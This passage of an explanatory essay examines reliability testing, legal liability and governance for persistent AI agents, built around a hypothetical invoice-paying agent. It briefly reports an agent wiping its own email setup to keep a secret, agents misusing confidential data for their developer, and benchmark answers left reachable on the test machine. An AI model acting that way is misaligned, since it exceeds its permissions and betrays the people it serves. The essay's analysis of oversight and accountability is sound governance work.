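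The study has other limits. It covers two benchmarks, uses one set of supporting software for each and relies on a language model to judge safety. Setting the models' randomness to zero may make the agents look more consistent than they would be at settings that maximise accuracy. The team's audit found that agents could reach some of GAIA's answers in a file on the test machine or on websites that host copies of the benchmark. The team blocked access to both before publishing the final results.

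For persistent systems, the study's most serious limitation is its short tasks. Rabanser and colleagues stopped each tau-bench task after five minutes and each GAIA task after ten. No agent had to work with a note it had written months earlier or keep going after a change of model. The researchers list memory drift, recovery from saved states and errors that build up over long operation as questions for future research.

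### Adding time to the measurements

Engineers traditionally define reliability over a period of time. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) cites the definition in the risk framework of the US standards institute NIST: the ability of an item to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. None of the twelve metrics includes a length of time. Rabanser and colleagues explain that the classical definition needs a clear notion of failure, a known mix of demands and specified operating conditions, none of which general-purpose agents have.

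The invoice company is in a better position because its agent does one job. It can define a failure as a payment of the wrong amount, to the wrong account, twice or late. It can take the mix of demands from last year's invoices, and it knows which systems the agent uses. It can therefore measure three lengths of time that the Princeton metrics leave out:

- Time between failures. At 10 errors in 250 working days, the average is 25 working days.
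- Time to detection, from the error until somebody notices it.
- Time to recovery, from detection until the records, the agent's memory and the money are all correct again.

The average number of uncorrected errors at any moment is the error rate times how long each error lasts. If the company takes 5 working days to detect an error and 2 to repair it, the average is 0.28 errors (10 ÷ 250 × 7). If detection takes 40 days and repair takes 5, the average is 1.8, even though the agent is just as accurate. The error on Norton Packaging's record took a long time to correct, and an earlier check could have prevented most of the nine wrong payments without any improvement in the agent. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends reporting two similar measures, recovery success and time to safety.

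Measurements also go out of date. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests regularly, because the software, data and documents around an agent keep changing. The company could keep a fixed set of 500 old invoices and add a sample of recent ones each month. If the agent gets worse on the old set, something in the agent has changed, such as its model, instructions or memory. If it gets worse only on the new invoices, the suppliers or the tax rules have probably changed.

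These repeated tests are harder to design for a persistent system than for an episodic one. Li and colleagues reset the database before every attempt and kept the runs apart so that no run could affect another. But the reset also removes the accumulated state that makes a persistent system risky. An invoice agent that starts each test with an empty memory might handle Norton Packaging's invoice perfectly in June, while the live agent keeps paying the wrong company. Each run should start from a copy of the live agent's current memory and use a copy of the payment system so that no money moves.

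### The cost of proof

A perfect test record can only put a probable upper limit on a system's failure rate, and that limit depends on the number of runs. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is 0.999^n, which drops below 5% at 2,995 runs. Claiming with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore requires about 3,000 runs without a failure. Dividing 3 by the target rate gives the approximate number of runs needed at this confidence level.

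| Claimed failure rate | Runs needed with no failures | Time at 40 invoices a day |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 7.5 working days |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 75 working days |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 3 years |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 30 years |

A single failure raises the number of runs needed for the 1-in-1,000 claim to about 4,700. Even an agent that fails once in 2,000 invoices, half the rate the claim allows, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 runs without an error. Someone also has to establish the right answer for every run, which takes a clerk 150 hours at three minutes per invoice. Strictly, the count starts again whenever the company changes the model. With three models in a year, each would handle about 3,300 invoices, enough for the 1-in-1,000 claim but not for the 1-in-10,000 one.

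The runs also have to be independent, so repeatedly running a few invoices is no substitute for running many different ones. Suppose the agent always fails on 1% of invoices, perhaps those in a foreign currency, and always succeeds on the rest. If the company picks 100 invoices at random and runs each 30 times, there is a 37% chance (0.99^100) that the sample contains no foreign-currency invoice. All 3,000 runs would then succeed, although the true failure rate is ten times the claimed one. With 3,000 different invoices, the chance of missing the problem would be practically zero.

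*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives the general formula for the variance of a measured success rate. With M tasks and N runs of each, the variance is (τ² + s²/N)/M, where τ² is the variation in difficulty between tasks and s² is the average variation between runs of the same task. Adding runs per task shrinks only the second term, while adding tasks shrinks both, provided that the tasks resemble the real work. The company can therefore use repeated runs to check whether the agent is consistent, but it needs many different invoices to estimate how often the agent fails.

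Aviation and industrial safety set much stricter targets. Rabanser and colleagues cite a US aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and put the dangerous-failure limit for the highest industrial safety level, SIL 4, at 1 in 100,000. Dividing 3 by the aviation target gives a requirement of three billion flight hours without a catastrophe. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than 340 years to fly that long, so engineers in these fields can't rely on counting failures alone. Their standards also specify the operating conditions, how engineers must develop the system, and how well it must detect its own faults.

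The company can borrow aviation's practice of setting stricter targets for worse failures, although a wrong payment is less serious than a plane crash and a rate per invoice is not comparable with a rate per flight hour. For example, it might accept a needless referral in 1 invoice out of 100 but a payment to the wrong account in only 1 out of 10,000.

The company could also reach the stricter target without waiting three years by testing the agent and a separate bank-account check individually. About 3,000 clean runs would support an error rate below 1 in 1,000 for the agent. The company could then give the check a varied set of payments to wrong accounts, and 29 catches in a row would support a miss rate below 1 in 10. Multiplying the two limits gives a rate of 1 in 10,000, though with somewhat less than 95% confidence. This calculation fails if the agent and the check share a weakness.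 For example, if both look up the account in the same supplier record, one wrong entry can make both fail.

### Will better models make this unnecessary?

Reliability needs to be measured separately from capability because two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as the two invoice agents with 90% success do. Some people expect reliability to follow from capability. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy, since a model that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent and can truthfully report complete confidence every time, but they point out that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

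In *New Paper*, a blog post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan are more open about how they could be wrong. They estimate that unpredictable failures would stop mattering for high-stakes autonomous work at an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%, and doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it. They also note that a straight line through their data would reach 100% reliability in about three years, but they don't believe this projection because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%.

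Data from 2026 are mixed on whether newer models are more reliable. The newest models on the tracker are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. According to Princeton University, all the models it added this year were clearly more accurate than earlier ones, but on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor. Li and colleagues tested later models and found a large improvement in consistency. If a model's results never varied, the share of tasks it completed in all 20 runs would equal its average success rate. For GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, that share was only about a quarter of the average success rate. For GPT-6 Astra, released nine months later, it was about 80% of the average. The Princeton finding that consistency barely improves may therefore be out of date, at least for this kind of office work. But Astra still failed 42% of the runs, so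 its success rate was far below 99.9%.

The Princeton score also depends on accuracy more than its designers intended. If an agent always claims to be 100% confident, its Brier score is its success rate, so its predictability rises as it gets more capable, even though its confidence is no more informative. This gives the objection some support, since part of the reliability score will improve along with the models. It is also a reason to look at discrimination separately.

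Above all, a company cannot know that its agent has reached 99.9% without testing it on thousands of its own invoices.

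## Who answers for what the system does?

Even a reliable invoice agent will make some errors in a year, and someone has to answer for each one. A supplier who is owed money will turn to the company. It is harder to say who inside or behind the company should explain the error and pay for it, and there are three well-known accounts of why.

### Why responsibility slips

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding accountability. One cause was what she called "many hands". Teams and companies build software together, so when it does harm, each contributor can blame the others. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) recounts the three other barriers she described: developers dismiss errors as unavoidable "bugs", people blame the computer as if it were a moral actor, and firms own software without accepting liability for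 it. The people involved with the invoice agent could use any of these excuses.

The main reply is that having many contributors makes responsibility harder to assign, but not impossible. A building contractor answers to the client for its subcontractors' mistakes and settles with them afterwards. Nissenbaum herself proposed a remedy of this kind, strict liability, under which a producer pays for harm without proof of fault. Such arrangements work best if the parties agree on them before anything goes wrong, because afterwards each has money at stake.

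Traditionally, the manufacturer or operator of a machine is responsible for what it does. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argues that nobody can predict, even in principle, how a machine that learns will behave, so nobody can fairly be held morally responsible or legally liable for what it does. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

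Matthias's argument is weak where it assumes that people must be able to predict the particular act. The company cannot know which invoice its agent will misread, but it can expect about ten errors a year from its own tests, including some payments to the wrong account. It accepted that risk when it switched the agent on. Matthias's argument is stronger when the kind of error is new. Few owners would have expected an agent to wipe its own email setup to keep a secret, as one did in *Agents of Chaos*, although owners who have read the study can expect it now. Even where blame would be unfair, somebody can still explain what happened and put it right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* makes the related point that looking only at who must pay compensation overlooks answerability.

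Elish (2019) worries in *Moral Crumple Zones* that blame will land on the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, the human operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame and so protect the technology. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to make sense of a confusing situation. Much of the press coverage focused on the pilots' mistakes. The clerk who approves payments in the finance department is in the same position as the pilots.

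But operators are sometimes careless, and if nobody could blame a clerk for a bad approval, the approval would mean little. A fair test of blame is whether the clerk had the time, information and authority to refuse. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, since few rejections and fast responses may be signs of rubber-stamping. A low rejection rate alone is ambiguous, because a careful clerk reviewing an agent that is right 99.9% of the time would also reject only one payment in 1,000. A legal comment on Mondaq recommends "reliance drills", in which the company deliberately inserts wrong data to see whether reviewers notice. If most clerks miss the planted errors, the company's design of the check is probably at fault.

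### What persistence adds

All three accounts apply to complex software in general. With a persistent system, the people and the software behind an error may also have changed before anyone notices it. The agent entered the wrong account number on Norton Packaging's record in March. Suppose the manager who wrote the agent's instructions changed jobs at the end of that month, and the vendor replaced the model in April. By the time Norton Packaging complained in May, a new model was acting on the old model's notes, under instructions from someone who no longer worked in finance. The new manager didn't write the instructions, the old one didn't see the payments, and the vendor can truthfully say that the current model never misread the email.

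IMDA recommends tying each agent's identity to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. Each option has a weakness when an agent runs for a year. A named person can leave, a department survives staff changes but gives no specific person a reason to check on the agent, and a supervising agent needs someone to answer for it too.

Agents can also hand work to other agents. The common law, which judges in countries such as England and the United States have developed case by case, limits when human agents can do this. Kolt (2025) explains in *Governing AI Agents* that they can typically appoint a subagent only if they reasonably believe that the principal, the person or company they act for, consents, or in an emergency when they cannot reach the principal. If the invoice agent passes its bank checks to another firm's verification agent, the company may not know that it has a new supplier.

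Human agents must also notice when their authority has ended. Kolt cites a rule in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, under which authority can end when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. A bookkeeper whose employer had just sold the packaging division would ask before paying the division's bills, but the invoice agent would keep paying them unless someone had anticipated the sale or told it.

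### Principals, agents and incentives

Economists have studied delegation for decades in principal-agent theory. A principal delegates work to an agent, usually a person or a firm, who knows more than the principal and may want something different. Hidden information is what the agent knows, and the principal doesn't, before the agent is hired, such as a job applicant's weaknesses. Hidden action is what the agent does afterwards without the principal seeing, such as skipping a tedious check. Agency costs are the losses that result when the agent's aims diverge from the principal's, plus the cost of keeping that divergence small.

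The standard remedies are to watch the agent and to give it a reason to do the work well. In a simple model, checking an invoice properly takes a clerk effort worth e, the company discovers a skipped check with probability p, and the clerk then loses F in pay or prospects. A purely self-interested clerk does the check if pF is at least e. If e is $2 and the company discovers one skipped check in 50, F must be at least $100. If it discovers one in ten, $20 is enough. The company can therefore choose between more monitoring and heavier penalties.

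Kolt finds that these problems apply to AI agents more readily than their solutions do. A company often cannot tell before deployment whether a general-purpose agent can do a specialised job, or afterwards whether it did the job well. This is in one respect harder than assessing a job applicant, who knows something about his own weaknesses, because perhaps nobody knows an AI agent's weaknesses until it has been tested. Divided loyalty is also a problem, though there is only limited evidence that AI agents pursue their own interests. Kolt's examples include an agent that uses confidential information for marketing or for training new models, which would benefit the firm that built it.

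Pay and penalties don't carry over to AI agents. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey: "robots don't necessarily care about money". If an agent doesn't care, F is zero in the model above, and no amount of monitoring will deter it. A developer could build an agent that cares about its own wealth, but the philosopher Matthew Oliver objects that this would create the very conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve. Kolt adds that AI agents often fail through incompetence, which a bonus cannot fix. The nearest equivalent to pay is the reward developers use in training, but the invoice company doesn't set that reward. A reward that captures only part of what people want can also go wrong in the same way as a badly designed bonus.

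Monitoring an AI agent has some of the benefits of monitoring an employee. It cannot pressure the agent into working harder, but it can find errors for people to correct. Some monitoring is also easier than with human staff, since developers can make an agent record its activity automatically and researchers can run experiments on it that they could never run on an employee. Kolt is still doubtful, because agents may act too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow, AI systems that monitor them share their weaknesses, and finding a problem does not prevent it. A clerk in the finance department could keep up with 40 invoices a day, but checking everything would take the 500 hours a year that the agent was meant to save.

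Incentives still matter, but they have to target people and firms that can change the system. To avoid a penalty, the software vendor might add a bank-account check, or the finance manager might read the monthly sample.

### One wrong payment

Suppose Norton Packaging's first invoice after the mix-up was for $6,000, above the limit for automatic payment. The agent presented the payment with its note that the supplier had confirmed the new bank details by email. A clerk approved it, and the money went to Norton Print. At least five parties had some part in this. IMDA's map of the agent industry also includes tool makers, and one organisation can play several roles.

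| Party | What it knew | What it could control | What it could be made to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | That its models sometimes confuse similar names, but nothing about this payment | Training, general safeguards, published warnings | Probably little, since its terms usually limit its liability |
| Platform that hosts the agent | Which model was running, and when it changed | Access controls, notice of model changes | Often only a credit against its fees |
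| Application builder | How the agent saves notes and edits supplier records | Could block payments to a changed account until someone phones the supplier | Damages for breach of contract, up to any agreed cap |
| Deploying company | Its suppliers, its payment rules and the clerk's workload | Whether to use the agent, its permissions, approval limits, sample checks | The $6,000 it still owes Norton Packaging, perhaps with interest |
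| Approving clerk | The supplier's name, the amount and the agent's note | Approve, refuse or ask | Little money, but possibly her job |

The company still owes the $6,000 because paying someone else does not normally settle a debt. It can usually demand the money back from Norton Print, which had no right to it. If Norton Print returns it, the company loses only some staff time and a little goodwill. If a fraudster had sent the email about new bank details, the money might be gone, and the parties would have to decide who bears the loss.

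Kolt suggests allocating liability by asking who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. He prefers this to asking who was to blame, because the people involved could use the agent's autonomy as an excuse. On this test, the application builder and the company should share most of the loss. The builder could have added the phone check once for all its customers, and the company could have insisted on it. The model developer may be the richest party, but it could have done little about this payment. The clerk could have stopped the payment, but she had only the agent's misleading note to go on, and she could not repay the loss.

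Contracts can produce a different result. If all nine $6,000 payments had gone to a fraudster, the company would have lost $54,000. A clause capping the builder's liability at an annual fee of $12,000 would have left the company to bear the other $42,000, however poor the software was. IMDA advises deployers to settle such obligations in their contracts and to reconsider whether they can tolerate the risk if gaps remain.

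### The law that already applies

Agency law has dealt with delegated work for centuries. A principal is bound by what its agent does with actual authority, express or implied. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that implied authority covers what the agent "reasonably understands" the task to require. A principal can also be bound by apparent authority, called ostensible authority in some countries. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), this arises when the principal's words or conduct represent to an outsider that the agent has authority and the outsider reasonably relies on that representation.

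Strictly, these rules don't apply to the invoice agent. Under the Restatement, only a person can be an agent, which includes companies and governments but not software. Kolt uses agency law only as a guide, and it gives sensible answers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical government agent with authority to refund fees up to 5,000 rupees. A refund below that ceiling is within its authority even if it rests on a false premise. Similarly, a payment to the wrong Norton is a mistake within the agent's job, so the company cannot disown it as unauthorised. Apparent authority could cover promises too. If the agent has handled all of a supplier's correspondence for eight months and tells the supplier that the company will now pay in 10 days instead of 30, the supplier has good reason to believe it.

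The comparison with human agents fails when an agent exceeds its authority. A human agent who does this becomes liable for what he did, as *AI Agents and the Law* points out. Software has no money, so the loss stays with the company or the supplier. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, principals typically try to escape liability by arguing that there was no agency relationship or that the agent exceeded its authority. If a company succeeded with either argument, the supplier would have nobody to sue unless it could show that the company had been careless.

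Air Canada denied responsibility for its chatbot's statements in Moffatt v. Air Canada, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the airline's chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's policy, on another page of the website, did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this a remarkable submission because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

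The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that gave wrong information rather than an agent that moved money. But the tribunal applied the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation and did not need a theory of machine agency. By the same reasoning, if the invoice agent wrongly told Norton Packaging that nothing was owed, the company using the agent would have trouble denying responsibility for the message.

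Under the Restatement, a principal is also liable for harm caused by its own negligence in selecting, training, retaining, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent. For a system that runs for a year, "retaining" and "supervising" matter most. A company that saw error rates rise for months and left the agent running would have a weak defence. Kolt sees two difficulties in adapting these rules to AI. First, liability for negligence covers only foreseeable harm, and AI agents can behave in ways that nobody foresaw. Second, if specialised agents had to meet a higher standard of care than general ones, rich developers might avoid building them and leave them to smaller firms with fewer resources for safety.

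An employer answers for an employee's wrongs partly because it controls how the work is done. Oliver warns that if the same test applied to AI, operators could avoid liability by failing to control their programs. A company could then reduce its legal risk by removing the clerk, when the rule should encourage it to keep the clerk.

In the European Union, the revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by that date and, with a few exceptions, may not make its rules stricter or looser. The directive treats software as a product, including AI systems and software supplied over the internet, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It also fits persistent systems better than its 1985 predecessor. A manufacturer that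 still controls a product after sale can be liable for a defect caused by an update or by the lack of one needed for safety. When judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider its ability to keep learning. They can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that one is likely.

The directive would still not help the invoice company. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or loss of data that they do not use professionally, whereas a payment to the wrong account is a purely financial loss. A family whose commercial AI assistant permanently destroyed its photographs would have a better case. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* records that the European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but announced its withdrawal in February 2025. Businesses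 that lose money therefore have to rely mainly on contracts and national negligence law.

### Should the agent be a legal person?

If nobody can sue an AI agent, one solution is to make it a legal person. Legal persons need not be human. A company is one, and it can own property, make contracts and be sued. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, proposes that AI agents function as autonomous, "legally identifiable business entities". Agents would stake tokens on a blockchain and lose them for misconduct. Ruan works for the NetX Foundation, and the design relies on the NetX token, so the paper also promotes a product.

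The strongest version of the proposal would give victims one party to sue. The invoice agent would hold a fund of, say, $100,000 to pay for its errors, so a supplier harmed by one would not have to work out which firm was at fault. The fund would stay with the agent when managers left or the vendor changed the model.

Critics have three good answers. First, an agent with too little money would shield its owners from claims they would otherwise have to pay. Second, losing its money would not deter the agent, and if a developer made it care about money, Oliver's conflict of interest would return. A company does not feel a fine either, but its shareholders lose money and its directors may lose their jobs, so they have a reason to change what the company does. Third, the deploying company could provide the same fund through a deposit or an insurance policy and remain liable itself.

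*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reports the idea that AI agents could be "legal actors", which have duties but are not legal persons. Those duties could give courts a standard for judging an agent's conduct, but somebody else would still have to pay when the agent failed to meet it.

### Is existing law and management enough?

The cases so far lend some support to the view that agents need no special governance. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Agentic AI at Scale* (2025) reports how an expert panel, assembled with Boston Consulting Group, responded to the claim that holding agentic AI accountable requires new management approaches. Of the panellists, 69% agreed or strongly agreed and 25% disagreed. The organisers chose the panel, so the figures show that informed people disagree, but not how common each opinion is. The claim was also about management, not law.

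One argument for new approaches, made by Jai Ganesh of Harman International, is that people's roles and limits can stay implicit because managers and workers use judgement, whereas an agent needs explicit rules and thresholds. Nobody has to tell an experienced clerk that Norton Print and Norton Packaging are different companies, or that a supplier who complains about nine missing payments should get a phone call. David Hardoon of Standard Chartered Bank adds that management models built for human-paced systems don't adequately track what an AI does. Both points matter more when an agent is persistent, because it keeps working after the people with the unwritten knowledge have left.

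On the other side, Ben Dias of the airline group IAG points out that managers already delegate to people whose decisions they cannot fully predict, and remain accountable by setting boundaries and watching results. Amit Shah of Instalily.ai suspects that calls for new oversight models are often a way to avoid naming one accountable human, and says governance should start with that name rather than a framework. Existing law gives both men some support. Norton Packaging can claim its money under the law of debt, and Moffatt recovered his from Air Canada, without any rule written for AI.

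The objection therefore holds for much of the company's relationship with outsiders. It is weaker inside the company and between the company and its vendors, where the law may establish who owes money but cannot provide evidence of what the agent did or a person who understands it. Shah observes that people already govern fast, complex and opaque systems such as nuclear power, algorithmic trading and aviation. But they use licences, technical standards and regulators made for those industries, so his examples are better evidence for formal frameworks than for ordinary management. Even Shah's demand for a named person requires some rules, because the company has to decide what information that person receives, whether she can stop the agent, and who takes over when she changes jobs.

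## What should be settled before the system is switched on?

The company has the most control over its invoice agent before it gives the agent a login. It should first ask whether the work needs an agent. IMDA points out that fixed software rules work better for some tasks. If most suppliers sent electronic invoices in one standard format, ordinary software could compare the order numbers and amounts, and the company would need an agent only for the exceptions.

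IMDA's risk assessment combines how bad a failure would be with how likely it is. Severity depends on how much error the business can tolerate, whether the agent can access sensitive data or outside systems, whether it can change records or only read them, and whether anyone can reverse its actions. Likelihood rises with the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and the surrounding system, exposure to outside material, and reliance on a vendor whose product the company cannot fully inspect.

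The invoice agent does badly on most of these factors. It reads emails from strangers, keeps bank details in long-term memory and makes payments, which IMDA lists among irreversible actions. In its favour, each invoice is fairly simple to process, and a clerk can easily correct a wrong match before the money goes out. IMDA also advises against running OpenClaw as supplied in systems that handle financial transactions, such as this one.

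The benefit also has to justify the risk. If clerks cost $40 an hour, the 500 hours of work that the agent replaces cost $20,000 a year. After a software fee of $12,000, the company saves $8,000, and two lost payments of $4,000 each would cancel that out. Any time clerks spend on approvals also reduces the saving. A company with ten times as many invoices might reach a different conclusion about the same agent.

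### Sorting the work into tiers

Risk should be rated separately for each type of task, because the same agent may do both harmless tasks, such as matching an invoice, and risky ones, such as changing a bank account. When Dayos, the automation company in IMDA's case study, was replacing its ServiceNow ticketing system with its own agent, it rated each type of IT ticket for severity, reversibility and ease of human review.

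| Dayos's tier | Tickets | What the agent does | Comparable invoice work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1, 60% of tickets | Password resets, access requests, status questions | Resolves the ticket with the employee; a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks | Matching invoices to orders, telling suppliers that an invoice has arrived |
| Tier 2, 30% | Changes to the list of accounts, failed connections between systems | Diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix; an engineer approves it | Large payments, invoices that do not match |
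| Tier 3, 10% | Software releases, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing | Changes to bank details, new suppliers |

Dayos fully automates only work that it can completely reverse, but a $200 payment to the wrong account may never be recovered. To automate small payments, the company has to accept a low limit on each loss instead of reversibility.

The tiers also depend on correct sorting. Dayos fixed the tier for each type of ticket in advance, but the agent judges how urgent and complex each new ticket is. The agent handles "access requests" without an engineer and must not touch "permission modifications", although an employee could describe the same change either way. The case study includes no figures on tickets put in the wrong tier. In the finance department, an agent could misread an email about a new bank account as a change of address. It would be safer for the supplier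 database to set the tier based on which field is about to change.

Other companies in IMDA's guide limit autonomy in different ways. Bank of Singapore, part of the OCBC group, uses agents to draft memos on the source of a customer's wealth. The agents start only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and people make every decision. The drug company MSD has five levels of agency, with light checks for the lowest and a technical review for the highest. It also confines vendors' agents to the vendors' own platforms by default, because they may be untested across several platforms. The companies are describing their own practice, so these examples show that tiering is workable but not how many failures it prevents.

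### The case against full autonomy

Dayos keeps its agent away from some tasks for now and plans to reconsider as safeguards improve. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), researchers at the AI company Hugging Face, want a permanent limit. They argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that risks to people grow as users give up control, and that nobody should build agents that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints.

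Their scale has five levels. At the first, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second the model chooses between paths, at the third it picks a tool and its inputs, and at the fourth it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth it creates and runs new code. Mitchell and colleagues then examine how moving up the scale affects values such as accuracy, privacy and security. An inaccurate model with one tool may call it wrongly, whereas a multi-step agent can make further errors that follow from the first. Security changes most at the top level. Below it, developers control which code the agent can use and can, for example, block contact with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code might create a vulnerability that the developers did not foresee.

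They acknowledge that some benefits, including assistance and efficiency, also grow with autonomy, but find no clear benefit in giving up human control altogether. As a warning, they cite a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the error by checking other warning systems. The example supports keeping someone who can overrule the system, but it concerns nuclear war and does not show that every lesser task needs the same protection.

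Supporters of full autonomy hope that it will help explain human intelligence or compensate for human error. Some also expect artificial general intelligence to be fully autonomous and to help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over such a system. This seems right as far as it goes, because the promised benefits come mainly from the system's abilities, and a very able system could still have an off switch. The essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* responds to their paper in a similar way, treating autonomy as something developers choose separately from capability.

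It is harder to decide which agents the ban should cover. A coding agent that writes and runs small programs on an isolated machine is at the top of the five-level scale, but it stays within predefined constraints and may be fairly safe. A ban that covers such agents is very broad, while one that covers only agents without constraints may not yet apply to anything, since *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. The invoice agent is one level below the top on either reading, because people decide which tools exist and the agent decides when and how to use them, yet it could send the company's money to a fraudster. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes agents in finer detail, by their autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality.

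Mitchell and colleagues also observed early in 2025 that technology companies had held back from releasing agents that buy things on their own. That restraint has weakened. *Provable Authority* (2026) lists payment or checkout protocols for agents from Google, Visa, and OpenAI with Stripe. A company considering an invoice agent therefore has to decide which limits to set and how a payment system will recognise them.

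### Giving the agent its own identity

Companies often run software under a service account, a login that belongs to a program instead of a person. Suppose the invoice agent shares an account named "finance-system" with the payroll program and a clerk's spreadsheet tool. If Norton Packaging's bank details are changed from that account, the log shows only that one of the three made the change. The company also can't shut the agent out without stopping payroll. If the agent uses a clerk's login instead, the log will record the agent's actions as the clerk's.

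NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, describes both habits as old security mistakes that agents are reviving. Long-lived access keys are another such mistake, because anyone who obtains one can use it, and people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. NIST recommends that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it. With a suitable credential, the agent's software can sign a request using a secret key, and the payment system can verify the signature without receiving the key. Someone could still steal the key, so NIST also recommends credentials that expire quickly and grant limited access.

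Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, want at least one person to be able to answer for each agent, without assuming that this person bears all the blame. They compare linking an agent to a legal identity with registering a car. The number plate does not display the owner's name, but the authorities can look it up. Similarly, a company could reveal the person behind an agent only to those with a right to know. Chan and colleagues also distinguish an agent from an instance of it. Two companies' agents might run on the same model and software but have different memories, tools and users, so each needs its own ID. The ID can link to certificates stating which tools the agent can access and how much autonomy it is allowed.

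IMDA adds that the log should show the capacity in which the agent acted. When a clerk asks it to find an invoice, it acts for her and should see only what she is allowed to see. When it prepares payments at six in the morning, it acts under the company's standing delegation.

Some of this is hard to do with current systems. IMDA notes that they usually assume a single user, and have difficulty when one agent serves several people with different permissions or creates other agents. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a white paper from the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, says that identity and authorisation for agents still need foundational work. *AI Identity* (2026) found no technical standard that covers the whole life of a delegation. NIST has begun a project on the subject, which Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) outlined in *Accelerating the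 Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Even a perfect identity system would not have prevented the invoice agent's mistaken payments to Norton Print, because it would only have confirmed which agent was making them.

### Delegating authority

South, Marro and colleagues (2025) set out a way to connect an agent to its principal in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. They build on OAuth 2.0, the protocol with which people let one online service use another, for example when a calendar reads an airline booking. OAuth already lets access continue while the person is offline, as a persistent agent requires. For the invoice agent, the steps would be:

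1. The finance manager logs in to an identity provider, which issues a token, a signed piece of data, confirming who she is.
2. She registers the agent, and a second token describes it. This token can include the agent's documentation and known limitations.
3. She signs a delegation token that refers to the other two. It states what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where to check whether she has revoked it.
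4. The agent presents the tokens to the payment system, which checks the signatures, the dates and the scope before it pays anything.

The payment system can then determine that it is dealing with an AI agent, whom the agent acts for and what it has permission to do. The reference in the third step can be a hash, a short fingerprint of the data that changes if the data changes. This could help with model updates. If the company puts the model version in the agent's token, a new version changes the hash, so the old delegation no longer matches and somebody has to sign a new one.

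South and colleagues distinguish the tasks an agent may perform from the resources it may use. "Pay valid invoices" describes a task, while "use the payment system to send up to $5,000 to accounts on the approved list" limits resources. They would rely mainly on resource limits, because ordinary software can enforce them even if someone tricks the model. In their example, a user could give a flight-booking agent a credit card number and tell it to keep to a budget, but it is safer for the booking service to store the card and enforce the spending limit.

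Formal rules of this kind are rigid and can become very long. Instructions in everyday language are easier to write, but people and models may disagree about what "sensitive data" includes. South and colleagues suggest that the manager describe the limits in her own words, a language model turn them into formal rules, and the manager check the result. They leave open how accurately models would translate the limits. The manager also has to understand the rules well enough to notice a mistake, which is hard if they run to 20 pages of code.

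Authority should not grow as it passes from one party to the next. IMDA's rule of thumb is that people should not give an agent permissions they lack, so a manager who can approve up to $10,000 should not let her agent pay $20,000. The same should apply when an agent passes work to another agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes credentials that use cryptography to stop a later delegation from widening the original permissions.

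However, checking each delegation separately does not limit total spending. Suppose the invoice agent may spend $50,000 a day and gives two other agents the same limit. Neither has more authority than the invoice agent, but together they can spend $100,000 a day. To prevent this, the protocol in *Provable Authority* reserves each payment against a shared total before it goes through. It also checks agents against the same organisational record of authority as human staff, so a company does not have to maintain two sets of limits. A simpler option for the invoice company is to forbid its agent to delegate at all, which IMDA recommends as the default.

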